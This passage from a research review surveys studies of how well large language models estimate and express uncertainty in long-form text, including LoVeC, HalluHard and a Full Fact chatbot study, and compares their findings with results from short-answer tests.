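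*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports that uncertainty measures in general, not only token probabilities, ranked errors noticeably less well in long text than on TriviaQA. The measures did better when the researchers turned each claim into questions and had the model answer them, which supports breaking a biography into short questions.

### What a reader would conclude

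Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed that a text counts as calibrated if readers can use it to make calibrated predictions. A reader sees a paragraph and later answers a related question by assigning a probability to each possible answer. For example, a doctor who reads "I estimate a 60% chance of condition A" in a case report should be able to assign condition A a probability of about 60%, and the condition should be present in about 60% of such cases.

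The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model merge them into one with phrases of confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that led a simulated reader to assign a high probability to the right answer. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy, whether the readers were people or language models. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

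This approach can give credit for hedges in ordinary prose, and a paragraph that leaves out the answer doesn't help the reader. But the score depends on both the text and the reader, so a reader who already knows the answer may do well with a poor text. Each training paragraph also came from a single question in an existing dataset, so the reward depended on one fact per paragraph, and most of the other claims didn't affect it.

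Later work replaced phrases with numbers, which a program can read and compare more easily. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. GPT-4o checked how much of each sentence was true. The results below are for Llama 3 scoring biographies it had already written, and the training didn't target biographies. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the sentences by confidence matches their order by truth, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

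| Signal | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| P(True) | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Agreement among sampled replies | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Trained score, fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Trained score, with reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.65 |

Before training, the model's stated confidence was nearly useless for ranking sentences by accuracy. Fine-tuning on examples of correct scores fixed most of this problem but barely changed the calibration error. Reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward then corrected the calibration and slightly improved the ranking. The final scores ranked sentences about as well as agreement between replies did, but took about a twentieth of the time because the model didn't have to write extra replies.

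Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models on TriviaQA, where the models did nearly as well as a method trained specifically for short answers. Training on long text helped with short questions, as it did in UNCLE. But a score for a whole sentence can't show which of its claims is doubtful.

### Long reasoning before a short answer

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of "long-form scientific QA". It covers 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models, and responses to the hardest science questions averaged about 2,400 tokens. The length comes from reasoning that ends in a choice among options or a number, and the benchmark grades only that final answer. The study therefore tests confidence in a short answer after long reasoning, and doesn't measure whether a model can tell which steps or claims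 are wrong.

Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale and were mostly unrelated to accuracy, though OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did somewhat better on difficult questions. Agreement among ten final answers was well calibrated across models and datasets.

A fourth method shows what happens when a tester scores a long output as one unit. It estimates a confidence for each token and multiplies them together. Even at 99% per token, a 1,000-token response gets

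$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

so every long response scored close to zero, whether its answer was right or wrong. Agreement avoids this by comparing only the final answers. It has no such shortcut for a biography, which doesn't end in one answer.

### Conversations and chatbots

HalluHard, the benchmark for which Fan and colleagues built the judge described earlier, is closer to how people use these models. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. The benchmark measures errors and doesn't require the model to state its confidence.

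In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In these rates, even a true statement counts as an error if its citation doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming questions, one invented function makes the whole reply an error.

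Errors became more common in later turns wherever models had to cite sources, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later. Errors became less common in programming conversations, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues separately tested models on 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as artworks shown only in local galleries and papers that don't exist. The models declined to answer far more often than in the long conversations. They were also more likely to decline when the artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. The short and long questions asked about different things, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the shorter form.

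For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the replies by hand against five criteria, one of which includes whether the chatbot's wording communicates uncertainty. The study didn't collect numerical confidence or measure calibration.

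Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Adding a confidence percentage would be a poor fix for the second error. If a rule applies in England but not in Scotland, for example, the reader needs to know that more than they need a lower confidence.

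### Which short-form findings recur

| Study | Recorded in long outputs | Comparison with short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (UNCLE) | Hedges and errors | The same facts |
| *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* | Confidence in each claim | None |
| Band and colleagues | Readers' forecasts | Short questions about each text |
| Zhang and colleagues (LoVeC) | Confidence in each sentence | A separate test on TriviaQA |
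| Meyer and colleagues | Confidence in each claim | Different facts |
| Abbasli and colleagues | Confidence in each claim | The replies answer short questions |
| Amit and colleagues (SALT) | Confidence in each item | Which signals work best on two other tests |
| Müller and colleagues | Confidence in the final answer | The final answers are short |
| Fan and colleagues (HalluHard) | Errors only | Different questions |
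| Full Fact | Errors and expressed uncertainty | None |

Several findings from short questions recur in long-form text. When small models have not been trained to state confidence, their stated confidence is poor at ranking their claims by how likely they are to be correct, and agreement among replies does better. Training can make stated confidence much more useful. Well-calibrated confidence can still be poor at separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

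Other findings from short answers don't carry over reliably to longer text. Models that learned to hedge in short answers hedged much less in paragraphs. Token probabilities, which often rank short answers well, gave mixed results on longer outputs. Amit and colleagues also ranked confidence signals by how well they worked on SALT and on two established tests. The SALT ranking was similar to the one for AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with the one for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. A developer who picks a confidence signal using multiple-choice questions may therefore pick the wrong one for long outputs.

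Only UNCLE tests how models express uncertainty about the same facts in both short answers and long-form text. It covers models from 2024 or earlier and records only whether they hedged. None of these studies asked a model for its numerical confidence in a fact both when the fact stood alone and when it appeared in a paragraph.
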